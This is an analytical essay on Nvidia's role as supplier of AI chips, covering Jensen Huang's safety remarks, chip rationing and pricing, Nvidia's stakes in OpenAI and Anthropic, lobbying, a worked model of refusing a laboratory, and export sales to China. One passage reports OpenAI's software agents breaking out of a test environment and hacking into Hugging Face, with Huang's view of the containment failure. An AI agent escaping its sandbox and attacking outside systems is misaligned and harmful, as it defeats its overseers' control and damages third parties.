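SpaceX leased its computers to one competitor after inspecting it. Nvidia sells to nearly every frontier developer at once, and Jensen Huang's reason for leaving their conduct to them is instead that the chips are general-purpose. That does not settle whether the seller is neutral. When a general-purpose product is scarce, its seller still decides who can use it, just as a shopkeeper with the last ten sacks of flour in town decides who can bake that week.

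Huang, one of Nvidia's founders, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 during a scandal over his private life and its implications for national security. The board reinstated him on 23 November, a day after President Trump called for his return, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief, ran the company in his absence and presented its third-quarter results.

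### Huang on safety and speed

In September 2026 the heads of AI laboratories were asking for a slower pace. Amodei's essay had called for coordination between companies, and *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) described laboratories that wanted a joint slowdown and independent oversight but said they could not arrange them alone. Huang suggested that their alarm about AI-driven hacking was also a sales pitch. He had made a broader charge in March, saying in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) that frightening the public about AI sometimes helps people raise money or get regulation that suits them.

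He gave his own advice in several appearances over the next month. In mid-September he said that a company without confidence in a product's safety should not release it, Business Today reports. He thought market forces would ensure this without new laws. He said a company that felt its AI was becoming uncontrollable should pause, fix the problem and continue. That week he also told a summit in Scotland, convened by King Charles, that a company should hold back a product that wasn't ready. In the same appearance he projected that Nvidia's chip sales would double, according to *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents* (Betz, 2026).

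On 18 September, Huang called for the industry to develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. Dina considered this the opposite of his earlier advice that companies pace themselves if they felt out of control (*Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026).

Five days later the New York Times published Huang's interview with Ezra Klein. Much of it was about how OpenAI's software agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huang saw two engineering problems in this, that the testers had failed to isolate the agents and that nobody had taught the agents which ways of reaching their goal were off limits. If laboratories could not contain their experiments at all, he said, "we have to shut the labs down"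 (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

On 14 October a Bloomberg interviewer asked Nvidia's CEO whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he answered, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*. He said he would talk to the company first. He added that Nvidia did not run other people's companies and that there was a limit to how far it would judge their use of a general-purpose technology.

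These statements are more compatible than the headlines suggest. Huang wants companies to build quickly and release carefully, and a company can do both. He and the laboratory heads disagree about whether that is enough. However, harm can occur before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them, and Huang needed a separate rule about containment.

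The other difficulty is competition. More than 1,300 laboratory employees signed a letter saying that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. When Klein raised this, Huang rejected it, saying that nobody was forcing the laboratories to ship untested products and that a company that ships an unsafe product faces civil and perhaps criminal liability. Liability is a good answer for a defect that injures people who can sue, but a much weaker one for a disaster too large for any company to pay for. It also doesn't protect a laboratory that delays by six months from losing its customers to one that didn't.

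Huang's remedies would also help Nvidia sell chips. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* that Huang wants AI systems to monitor other AI systems, that he told Klein the computing used for evaluation could grow tenfold, and that Nvidia is hiring a team to sell containment technology. A commercial motive doesn't make him wrong, and the laboratories have motives too. But Nvidia was telling its customers to speed up while several of them were asking for help to slow down, and its position as a supplier lets it do more than advise them on speed.

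### Who gets the chips

In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Jensen Huang*), Huang explained how Nvidia rations its chips. He denied Patel's suggestion that Nvidia spreads scarce chips around to keep small cloud companies alive. He said that customers share their forecasts with Nvidia and then place purchase orders, which Nvidia fills "first in, first out", though a customer whose data centre isn't ready may have to wait while Nvidia serves someone else. He also said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, and that it quotes a price and keeps to it even if demand "goes through the roof".

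He had given the same assurance in February 2024, when he told investors that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid allocating them unnecessarily. Robison (2024), in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, explained that the assurance was necessary because customers who suspected favouritism might order more chips than they needed or buy from AMD.

A queue is fairer than private favour, but it still helps customers who can commit billions of dollars early. The exception for readiness helps those who already have land, buildings and electricity. Universities have none of these advantages, and neither do new companies without wealthy backers.

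While defending sales of less advanced chips to China, Huang also told Patel that Nvidia makes sure American laboratories hear about its newest technology first and get the first chance to buy it. This preference is Nvidia's decision about who should lead in AI, though many people would approve of it.

The fixed price makes a place in the queue more valuable. An auction would raise the price until demand matched the supply of chips. At a fixed price, buyers want more chips than are available, and those who get them gain the difference between the price and what the chips are worth. That difference has been large. Kress said in November that customers renewing long rentals of Hopper processors, an older Nvidia generation, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

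### Prices and the yearly schedule

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent in the quarter to 25 October, so customers paid roughly four times what it cost Nvidia to supply its products. Huang told Stratechery that a data centre drawing one gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which perhaps $15 billion to $17 billion goes on land, power and the building. Computers, networking and storage make up the remaining 70 percent or so. Under the formula Akimitsu uses, a 10 percent rise in the price of this equipment would increase the data centre's total cost by about 7 percent.

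Prices like these should push large buyers toward other chips. Patel argued that a rival chip does not have to match Nvidia's, because its buyer avoids paying Nvidia's margin. Huang replied that the firms that help make custom chips themselves take margins of about 65 percent. If two chips each cost $30 to make, Nvidia's sells for $100 at a 70 percent margin, and the custom chip sells for about $86 at a 65 percent margin. The buyer saves about 14 percent, but that saving disappears if the custom chip does 14 percent less work.

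During a shortage, the price of Nvidia's chips has little effect on the pace of AI. Nvidia can sell every chip it makes at the current price or a lower one, so a cut would only leave its customers with more money. The price has more effect on the direction of AI, because it shuts out buyers with less money and funds Nvidia's investments in other buyers. If chips were plentiful, a price cut would lead customers to use more of them, and AI would advance faster.

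Nvidia's product schedule affects pace more directly. The company releases a new generation every year, and Huang listed the next four for Patel: Vera Rubin in 2026, Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027, Feynman in 2028, and an unnamed generation in 2029. He promised that the cost of a token, the unit in which AI services meter usage, would fall about tenfold each year. He also claimed that Blackwell was 50 times as energy-efficient as Hopper, the previous generation, although its transistors had improved by only about 75 percent in three years. The rest of the gain came from the design of the whole system and its software.

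These figures come from the seller, but customers evidently believe new generations are worth buying. The first production shipments of Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in a single quarter, Observer reports. A developer that can't get more electricity can still do more AI computing in the same building by installing more efficient chips. If Nvidia released a generation every two years instead, the change would affect every customer without Nvidia having to single out any laboratory. Google and AMD would presumably keep to their own schedules, which limits how much Nvidia could slow the field by itself.

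### Orders to factories

Other companies must build factories years before Nvidia can sell what comes out of them. Patel said Nvidia had committed nearly $100 billion to buying chip manufacturing, memory and packaging, and cited a report that the total would reach $250 billion. Huang said he also influences suppliers informally, by telling their heads how large the AI industry will become and why. He said they invest because they know Nvidia can sell what they make. The memory maker Micron invested heavily after one such meeting. Advanced packaging was a bottleneck until Nvidia and its suppliers repeatedly doubled capacity over two years.

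Huang believes that no shortage of this kind has to last more than two or three years. He doesn't always have to persuade ASML directly to build more machines because, he said, ASML will be convinced once TSMC is. The number of chips on sale in 2029 therefore depends partly on what Huang tells a few executives in 2026. Unlike Samuel Brannan, who stocked up on mining supplies before the gold rush, Huang persuades his suppliers to expand their production capacity.

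The same orders affect direction, because a factory slot that Nvidia has reserved isn't available to anyone else. Patel asked whether this was Nvidia's real protection against competitors, since a rival might design a good chip and find no memory to go with it. Huang agreed that it was one thing Nvidia could do that others would find hard. These orders also weaken the premise that another seller would step in if Nvidia refused a laboratory, because the other sellers might be short of parts that Nvidia had bought.

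### Stakes in the laboratories

Patel said Nvidia had reportedly invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, and Huang didn't dispute the figures. Huang's account of how he came to make these investments reveals a lot about the influence of suppliers.

Patel had asked why so much of Anthropic's computing ran on other companies' chips, mainly Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and said that the growth of both chips was entirely due to Anthropic. He blamed himself for Anthropic's reliance on them. Some years earlier, Anthropic had needed billions of dollars, more than any venture capital firm would put into a laboratory. Google and Amazon provided the money, and in return Anthropic used their chips. Nvidia wasn't in a position to invest that much, and Huang had not understood that the laboratories had no other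 options. He told Patel he would not make the same mistake again.

A defender of Nvidia could cite this story as an example of a replaceable supplier, since one supplier stayed out, two others took its place, and Anthropic grew anyway. But the story also implies that Anthropic might not have grown if every supplier had stayed out, so suppliers may be irreplaceable as a group even if each one is replaceable. Huang now wants Nvidia to be one of the suppliers that provide the money.

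Huang makes a stronger claim about the specialised companies that rent out AI computers, saying that CoreWeave and others like it would not exist without Nvidia's support. According to the reports Patel cited, that support included a $2 billion investment in CoreWeave and a promise to cover up to $6.3 billion if its plans fell short. Huang's rule is that Nvidia should do as much as necessary and as little as possible. He means that it takes on only what nobody else would do, so a supplier that follows this rule cannot also say that its help makes no difference.

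The sums have grown since April. By 25 October Nvidia had given guarantees that could cost it up to $118 billion, Observer reports. Up to $105 billion of this is for one campus in Ohio, where OpenAI plans to rent space for Nvidia hardware. The guarantees take effect one building at a time, and Nvidia had paid nothing on any of them by then. It had also signed $32 billion of agreements that depend on specialist cloud companies finding finance and getting their equipment running. In some of these deals Nvidia sells the equipment and takes a share of what the cloud company earns by renting it out. Kress told investors that the company was "rigorously evaluating" further commitments of this kind.

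Huang insists that none of this amounts to choosing sides. He said that when Nvidia invests in one laboratory it invests in all of them, because picking winners is not its job. His reasoning draws partly on Nvidia's own history. When it started, there were about 60 companies making 3D graphics chips, Nvidia's first design was "precisely wrong", and anyone predicting which companies would survive would have ruled it out first.

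This is a good reason for a supplier to be modest about predicting commercial success. The investments are still not neutral, because the reported stake in OpenAI is three times the stake in Anthropic, and nearly nine-tenths of the guarantees support one building project for OpenAI. Investing in every laboratory would also be a decision about the pace of AI development, since it gives all of them more money to spend on computers.

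Owning a stake in a laboratory also changes a supplier's moral relationship to it. SpaceX earns its rent whether or not Claude is good, while a shareholder makes money if the laboratory succeeds. Huang told Patel that he wants OpenAI to exist and to scale. In Kutz's terms, Nvidia has moved from facilitator towards participant, which weakens the excuse that somebody else would have helped.

### Lobbying

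Nvidia can also influence AI by shaping government policy. Huang told Stratechery he had been surprised at how deeply people he calls "doomers" were integrated into Washington and how much they affected policymakers. He has since become influential there himself, successfully lobbying the Trump administration to ease export controls on advanced chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

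At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of having "lobbied hard" to remove chip restrictions from the previous year's defence bill, and of succeeding. She also listed $1 million for Trump's inauguration, $1 million to dine with him, and a $25 million pledge from Nvidia for the White House ballroom. Warren is a political opponent, and she did not show that the money bought anything. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) contains her full statement.

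Under the "selling shovels" argument, the legislature decides what limits to place on sales. A supplier that has helped to defeat a limit therefore shares responsibility for its absence, although any company may argue against a law it considers foolish. Huang told Klein that he supports independent safety auditors for the laboratories, and he relies on existing liability law. These outside checks would apply to Nvidia's customers, whereas Warren was talking about limits on what Nvidia may sell.

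### If Nvidia refused one laboratory

Huang's promise to cut off an unsafe developer raises the question of what a refusal would achieve. Suppose a supplier makes 1,000,000 chips a year and refuses, on safety grounds, a laboratory's order for 300,000 that it would normally fill in full. The effect depends on how many chips other customers want.

| | Severe shortage | Mild shortage | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
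| Total orders | 1,500,000 | 1,200,000 | 900,000 |
| Orders from everyone else | 1,200,000 | 900,000 | 600,000 |
| Chips sold without a refusal | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| Chips sold after the refusal | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 600,000 |
| Fall in total | 0 | 100,000 | 300,000 |

In a severe shortage, the laboratory's rivals and other customers take all 300,000 chips. Total compute stays the same and only direction changes. With slack, nobody wants the refused chips, total compute falls by the whole order and the pace of AI slows. In between, some of the chips find buyers. The general rule is

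fall in total = refused order − unmet demand

where unmet demand is the number of chips that customers wanted but could not get before the refusal. If unmet demand is larger than the refused order, the fall is zero.

All the evidence from late 2026 points to a severe shortage. Huang said in October that supply and demand would balance eventually, "but not today". Rental prices are better evidence than his forecasts, because customers would not pay twice as much for old processors if new ones were easy to get. Rents for the Blackwell Ultra B300 chip had also risen by more than 60 percent since its introduction. Nvidia supplied these figures, but it had legal reasons not to mislead investors.

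A case close to the worked example arose in November, when new American rules barred advanced chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that this might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue the following year, roughly a tenth of its annual sales at current rates. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Kress answered that the rules would not reduce revenue at all, because other customers were already waiting for chips such as Vera Rubin. If she was right, the rules changed who gets the chips but not how many are sold.

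For now, then, a refusal by Nvidia would mostly affect the direction of AI development. But total compute is only a rough guide to its pace. Progress at the frontier would slow if the 300,000 chips went from the most advanced laboratory to banks that wanted customer-service chatbots, even with every chip in use, but it would hardly slow if they went to a second laboratory close behind the first.

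A laboratory that Nvidia refused to supply could also rent Nvidia chips from a cloud company, unless Nvidia persuaded the cloud companies to refuse it too. Five large cloud companies account for about 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to a figure Patel used, and Huang said that most of those chips serve the cloud companies' own customers. Nvidia also can't take back chips it has sold, whereas Musk claims a right to reclaim the computers that SpaceX leases out. Nvidia's leverage comes from the next generation of chips, because a laboratory that couldn't get them would soon be paying far more per token than its competitors.

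That leverage varies by laboratory. Anthropic could rely on Google's and Amazon's chips, at some cost and delay. OpenAI has deals with AMD and plans for its own chip, but Huang described it as "vastly Nvidia", so it would have more to lose.

The shortage should make Huang's threat more credible, because Nvidia would lose almost no sales by carrying it out. Nvidia's investments make the threat less credible. Nvidia has the most leverage over OpenAI, but it would also lose the most by harming it. Cutting off OpenAI would damage a company in which Nvidia reportedly holds a stake of up to $30 billion, and Nvidia might have to pay on the guarantees for the Ohio campus if OpenAI could no longer use it.

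A supplier that wanted to slow AI as a whole could order fewer chips from TSMC or release new generations less often, but refusing a customer would not be enough. Either change would cost Nvidia a great deal of money, and Huang doesn't think either is necessary.

### How general the chips are

Nvidia's chips have many uses. Huang mentioned molecular dynamics, fluid dynamics, particle physics and a supercomputer for drug discovery at the pharmaceutical company Lilly. He believes that Nvidia would be very large even if AI didn't exist. Patel pointed out that Nvidia was not making $60 billion a quarter from pharmaceuticals and quantum physics. In the quarter to October, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue. Not all of the data-centre revenue was for AI, but AI produced the growth.

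How general Nvidia's chips are also depends on what they are compared with. Huang contrasts them with Google's TPUs, which do fewer things. But when Patel asked why large customers still needed Nvidia's help, Huang said that his chips were "not as general purpose as a CPU", the ordinary processor in any computer. He compared a CPU to a Cadillac, which anyone can drive, and Nvidia's chips to racing cars, which take expertise to get the most out of. He called the number of Nvidia engineers assigned to the AI laboratories "insane", and said that their adjustments to a laboratory's software often make its model run 50 percent faster, or two or three times as fast.

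That help is tailoring, because the work is specific to one customer's system. An engineer who doubles the speed of a laboratory's model helps the laboratory about as much as a second delivery of chips would have. If the laboratory's project were wrong, the engineers would be more like Reagle's database consultants than his facial-recognition researcher. The premise that the product is general-purpose fits a chip that Nvidia ships to a cloud company and never sees again, but not the work its engineers do inside the laboratories.

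Like Huang, other people in the AI supply chain reason that their products are neutral because they are general-purpose. *Thinking Upstream* (Widder and Wong, 2023) describes interviews that David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus conducted with people at different points in the chain. Developers near the top thought their products were too general-purpose to need ethical scrutiny, while those further down felt unequipped to fix the problems that reached them. Widder and Wong call such problems "ethical debt", by analogy with shortcuts in code that somebody else has to fix later.

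The interviews show how people think about their responsibility, not whether they are right. The people upstream may be right that ethics is a task for those who know the final use. But this works only if the people downstream can do the task, and the interviewees downstream said they couldn't. Similarly, Huang leaves the pace of development to the laboratories, but the 1,300 laboratory employees say in their letter that no laboratory can slow down alone.

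Chips are only partly comparable to software. A flawed software component passes its flaws to everything built from it, and its maker may be the only one who can correct them. A chip has no biased training data to pass on. Nvidia instead affects how many chips customers get, how fast those chips are and how soon they arrive, and customers downstream cannot easily change any of these.

### The case against judging customers

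A defender of Nvidia can accept all of this and still think that Huang should judge his customers as little as possible. Most of what they do is harmless or good. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models write software, answer students' questions and help scientists, and refusing to sell chips to these companies would disrupt those uses along with whatever Nvidia objected to. Turning away a frontier laboratory withdraws a service from millions of people who have done nothing wrong, whereas little of value is lost when a gun maker turns away one suspicious buyer.

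Judging customers would also give Nvidia an unelected veto over research, and with most of the market for AI chips it could enforce one far more widely than SpaceX could. Huang sees science fiction in warnings that many AI researchers take seriously, so anyone who fears he is too relaxed about safety should hesitate before asking him to enforce safety. The White House might also gain control of the veto and use it to punish laboratories it disliked. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that Trump told CNBC his intervention in Huang's reinstatement had been "very important", and a chief executive who owes his job to a president may find it hard to refuse him a favour.

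This is a serious objection to a veto at Huang's discretion. But Nvidia would still have power without a veto, since it already decides how many chips to order, whom to tell first and which companies to finance. As with SpaceX, an independent evaluator could decide when supply should stop. Huang would only have to combine two positions he already holds to accept this: that laboratories should have outside audits, and that a laboratory unable to contain its experiments should shut down.

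Nvidia can screen its buyers when it has a reason to. According to Dina's article on the October interview, Nvidia drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan in 2025, and more than half of its earlier customers in the region were no longer cleared to buy. Nvidia can therefore turn away many customers and still double its revenue. This doesn't prove that it could decide well whether a laboratory is safe, which requires much more judgment than establishing who a buyer is.

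Even where the defence succeeds, it covers only part of Nvidia's business. A supplier that shouldn't judge its customers has a reason to sell to all of them on the same terms, but that reason doesn't extend to buying shares in them, guaranteeing the buildings they plan to rent or sending engineers to speed up their models. Nvidia chose to do these things because it expected them to be profitable, and it could stop without vetoing anyone's research.

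## Selling AI chips to China

In a shortage, any chips Nvidia refuses to sell to one American laboratory go to its other customers. Huang defends sales to China with a different argument, that buyers Nvidia refuses will get their chips from Huawei. Huawei is a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, and its Ascend processors are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. If he is right, Nvidia would lose a market by refusing to sell, and Chinese developers would be about as well equipped as before.

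### What Washington allowed and what arrived

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later to catch chips that companies had designed to fall just below the limits, as Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop* explains. Nvidia designed the weaker H20 chip to comply. The Trump administration halted its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

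In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds, a payment he called a tariff (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) gives the dates). Officials had apparently accepted part of Huang's reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that they concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's push to make its own. Under a January 2026 rule, the government would review each application, shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*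 (2026) reports.

Far fewer chips reached China than Washington approved. Nvidia hoped to send 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). By May, ten Chinese firms had American permission to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had delivered none, and the firms had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). From December 2025 to May 2026, the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval from Beijing, sources told Reuters (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

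Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's Colette Kress said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Two weeks later Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. Nvidia had by then given up sales that the government still permitted, so it could restrict its sales more than policy required.

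### The exchange between Patel and Huang

Patel interviewed Huang in April, days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, for 27 years. Patel said he had no settled view on chip sales and liked to argue against his guests. He asked Huang whether America would be in danger if Chinese companies and the Chinese government had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

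Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity, which China already had in abundance. He added that China made about 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips, employed half the world's AI researchers and had plenty of energy. He thought the safest course was for American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other and agree on what not to use AI for.

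Patel replied that the quantity of compute mattered. By some estimates, China's output of computing power was a tenth of America's. With more compute, American laboratories reached dangerous capabilities first, and Anthropic could use its lead to help companies fix their software before anyone else had a similar model. The quantity of compute also affected what a country could do with a finished model, since a million automated hackers would be more dangerous than a thousand.

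Huang thought this worked only if China had no compute to begin with. He said China already had enough for the danger Patel described, and could make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, because it had electricity to spare. He said that China's 7-nanometre chips, which have larger and less efficient transistors than Nvidia's latest, were comparable to Hopper, and that developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper.

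Patel then asked why Huawei would replace every chip Nvidia withheld, when Huawei's 910C had only a third to a half of the H200's performance. Huang said the Chinese used twice as many chips. Patel saw a contradiction between Huang's claims that Nvidia would win in China because its chips were better and that China would do exactly the same without them. Huang disagreed, on the grounds that people take the only option they have when there is no better one.

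That explains why Huawei finds customers when Nvidia doesn't sell to China, but it does not show that those customers end up with as much computing power. If Nvidia's chips are better, its refusal to sell leaves them with less unless Huawei makes enough extra chips to compensate. The threshold claim is also incomplete. China may well have enough compute to train one model like Mythos, but every additional chip lets it run more copies and try more experiments.

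When Patel said that any extra compute helps, Huang asked him to admit that any extra sale helps the American technology industry. Huang had earlier denied that sales to China make a difference. Later he said that of course Nvidia would be sending China compute, asked "So what?", and argued that the sales were worth it anyway.

Huang expected the benefit to be long-term. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download. He argued that if Nvidia leaves, they will write for Huawei's hardware, and their models will create demand for it in India, the Middle East and Africa. Patel doubted that buyers would be locked in. He said that American laboratories already run their models on several kinds of chip, and that Tesla's and Apple's sales in China did not stop Chinese companies from taking over those markets. Huang answered that changing computers is much harder than changing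 cars. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

DeepSeek did almost exactly that the same month. It optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips and gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huang was right about where Chinese developers were heading. But DeepSeek also published V4 in standard formats that work with Nvidia's software, which supports Patel's view that models can move between chips. Huawei's plans also make the threat abroad less immediate. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said the company would not export AI chips on a large scale because it could not meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

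Huang was still making the long-term argument in December. In remarks for a closed congressional interval, he warned that American restrictions give Huawei a protected home market, and compared them with the loss of leadership in 5G mobile networks (IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*). The events of 2026 weaken this argument, because Beijing itself was protecting the market. Although Washington licensed the H200, Chinese officials kept most of the chips out and urged firms to run their models on domestic processors. Huang could reply that earlier American restrictions had made Beijing afraid to depend on American chips. That is plausible, but it would mean that lifting the restrictions was not enough to undo the damage.

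### Amodei's nuclear comparison

Amodei made his remark about selling nuclear weapons to North Korea at Davos in January 2026, three months before the interview. Patel put a version of it to Huang in which the seller boasts that Boeing made the missile casings. This version is aimed at Huang's long-term argument, since American-made casings would be little comfort if the missiles were in the wrong hands.

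Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then tried enriched uranium, which has both good and bad uses. Huang called that a lousy analogy and said Nvidia was selling a chip, which China could make for itself. He argued that the same logic could justify restricting memory chips, ordinary processors or electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory.

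Most people would condemn a company for selling North Korea a warhead even if another seller would have done it instead, because they think some sales are wrong no matter who else would make them. Anyone who accepts Amodei's comparison of selling chips to China with such a sale must therefore also think it doesn't matter whether China could get chips elsewhere. Huang's reply that China can make its own chips matters only if chips are not like warheads.

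Enriched uranium is a closer match to AI chips, because it fuels power stations as well as bombs and the amount matters. But Patel was wrong to suggest that countries do not export it, since they sell reactor fuel to states that accept international inspection. The analogy therefore supports selling chips under conditions at least as well as it supports a ban, though no inspectors check how Chinese data centres use the chips.

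Both men have money at stake. Nvidia wants the sales. Huang complained that the restrictions sacrificed a whole market "for the benefit of one company", and Anthropic does compete with Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that neither had changed his position by December, when Amodei still opposed selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

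### How much a refusal withholds

Suppose a seller refuses an order for 200,000 chips, and a year later a rival supplies the equivalent of 60,000. The buyer has waited an extra year for 30 percent of what it ordered and never gets the rest.

Losses and delays can be added together in chip-years, where one chip-year is one chip working for one year. Over four years the original order would have provided 800,000 chip-years. The rival's 60,000 chips work for three of those years and provide 180,000. The refusal therefore withholds 620,000 chip-years, of which 560,000 are lost because the chips never come and 60,000 because the replacements come late. In general,

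chip-years withheld = N × (1 − r) × T + N × r × d

where N is the number of chips refused, r the share that the rival replaces, T the period in years and d the delay. The first term is the loss and the second is the delay. For 200,000 chips over four years, the total varies as follows:

| Share replaced | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 590,000 | 620,000 | 680,000 |
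| 60% | 380,000 | 440,000 | 560,000 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |

If a rival takes a year to replace every chip, the buyer still ends up 200,000 chip-years short. That delay can matter a great deal in a fast-moving field. If the compute used to train models doubles every six months, as in the estimate Akimitsu cites, the largest training run will need four times as much by the time the replacements arrive.

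The result also depends on how many years are counted. If only the first year is counted, the refusal in the example withholds everything, however good the rival is. Patel was worried about "these few critical years", while Huang was thinking about who would supply the world's computers afterwards. They could therefore have agreed on r and d and still disagreed about whether to sell.

Only chips that the rival makes *because of* the refusal count towards r. If Huawei would have made and sold the same chips anyway, they don't replace Nvidia's, because the buyer would have had both. r can also be larger than one. Huang's argument about a protected market implies that a refusal gives Huawei the customers and money to increase its output by more than Nvidia withheld. With a one-year delay, the refusal in the example would leave the buyer with more compute over four years only if r were above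 4/3, which means Huawei would have to make the equivalent of at least 267,000 additional chips because of the refusal.

### Huawei's output and quality

Tom's Hardware reported in May that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and was expected to fall short of demand. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes them on a 7-nanometre-class process without ASML's most advanced machines, and gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC. In September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Xu claimed that Ascend outsold Nvidia in China but conceded that each chip was less powerful than Nvidia's best.

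Patel's ratio of a third to a half was for the older 910C. If it also held for the 950PR, a buyer would need 400,000 to 600,000 of them to replace 200,000 H200s, which is more than half of the 750,000 Huawei planned to make that year. All 750,000 would equal 250,000 to 375,000 H200s, fewer than were waiting in Hong Kong. This is only a rough guide, because the 950PR may perform better than the 910C.

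Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had already placed orders for those chips, and the price of a 950PR had reportedly risen by about 20 percent. A manufacturer that sells everything it can make cannot quickly produce much more when a rival withdraws. So in 2026, r was probably closer to zero than to the 30 percent in the example.

Prices support this. A person familiar with the market told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers with a good substitute would not pay that much. When Washington restricted Chinese firms' use of foreign data centres in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). Lau has an interest in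 looser rules, but so does Huang, who says China can do without the chips.

Huang's claim that China has a lot of compute is better supported. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects China to have the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2026 and to add about 1.3 million in 2027, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026). The H200 has about the same raw processing power as the H100, with more memory. Refusing to sell China 200,000 H200s would therefore withhold processing power equal to about 12 percent of the 2026 total, and the 600,000 in Hong Kong would have added about a third. Without these chips, Chinese AI development would be slower but would not stop.

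American chips may become easier for China to replace. SMIC was trying to increase its most advanced chipmaking capacity fivefold in two years, and Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Nobody can say how much of that growth the American restrictions caused, since the Chinese government wanted a domestic industry anyway.

Buyers can also replace Nvidia's restricted chips with weaker Nvidia chips that the rules allow. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of one such graphics card, according to CNA. Others use smugglers. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, including servers containing Nvidia chips. Both routes make a refusal to sell less effective, but they hardly show that a rival would have supplied the chips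 instead.

### If replacement were complete and immediate

If all this changed and Huawei could immediately replace every chip Nvidia refused to sell with an equally good one, r would be 1, d would be 0, and refusing to sell would deprive buyers of nothing. Three philosophers have asked whether a person who makes no difference in this way can still act wrongly.

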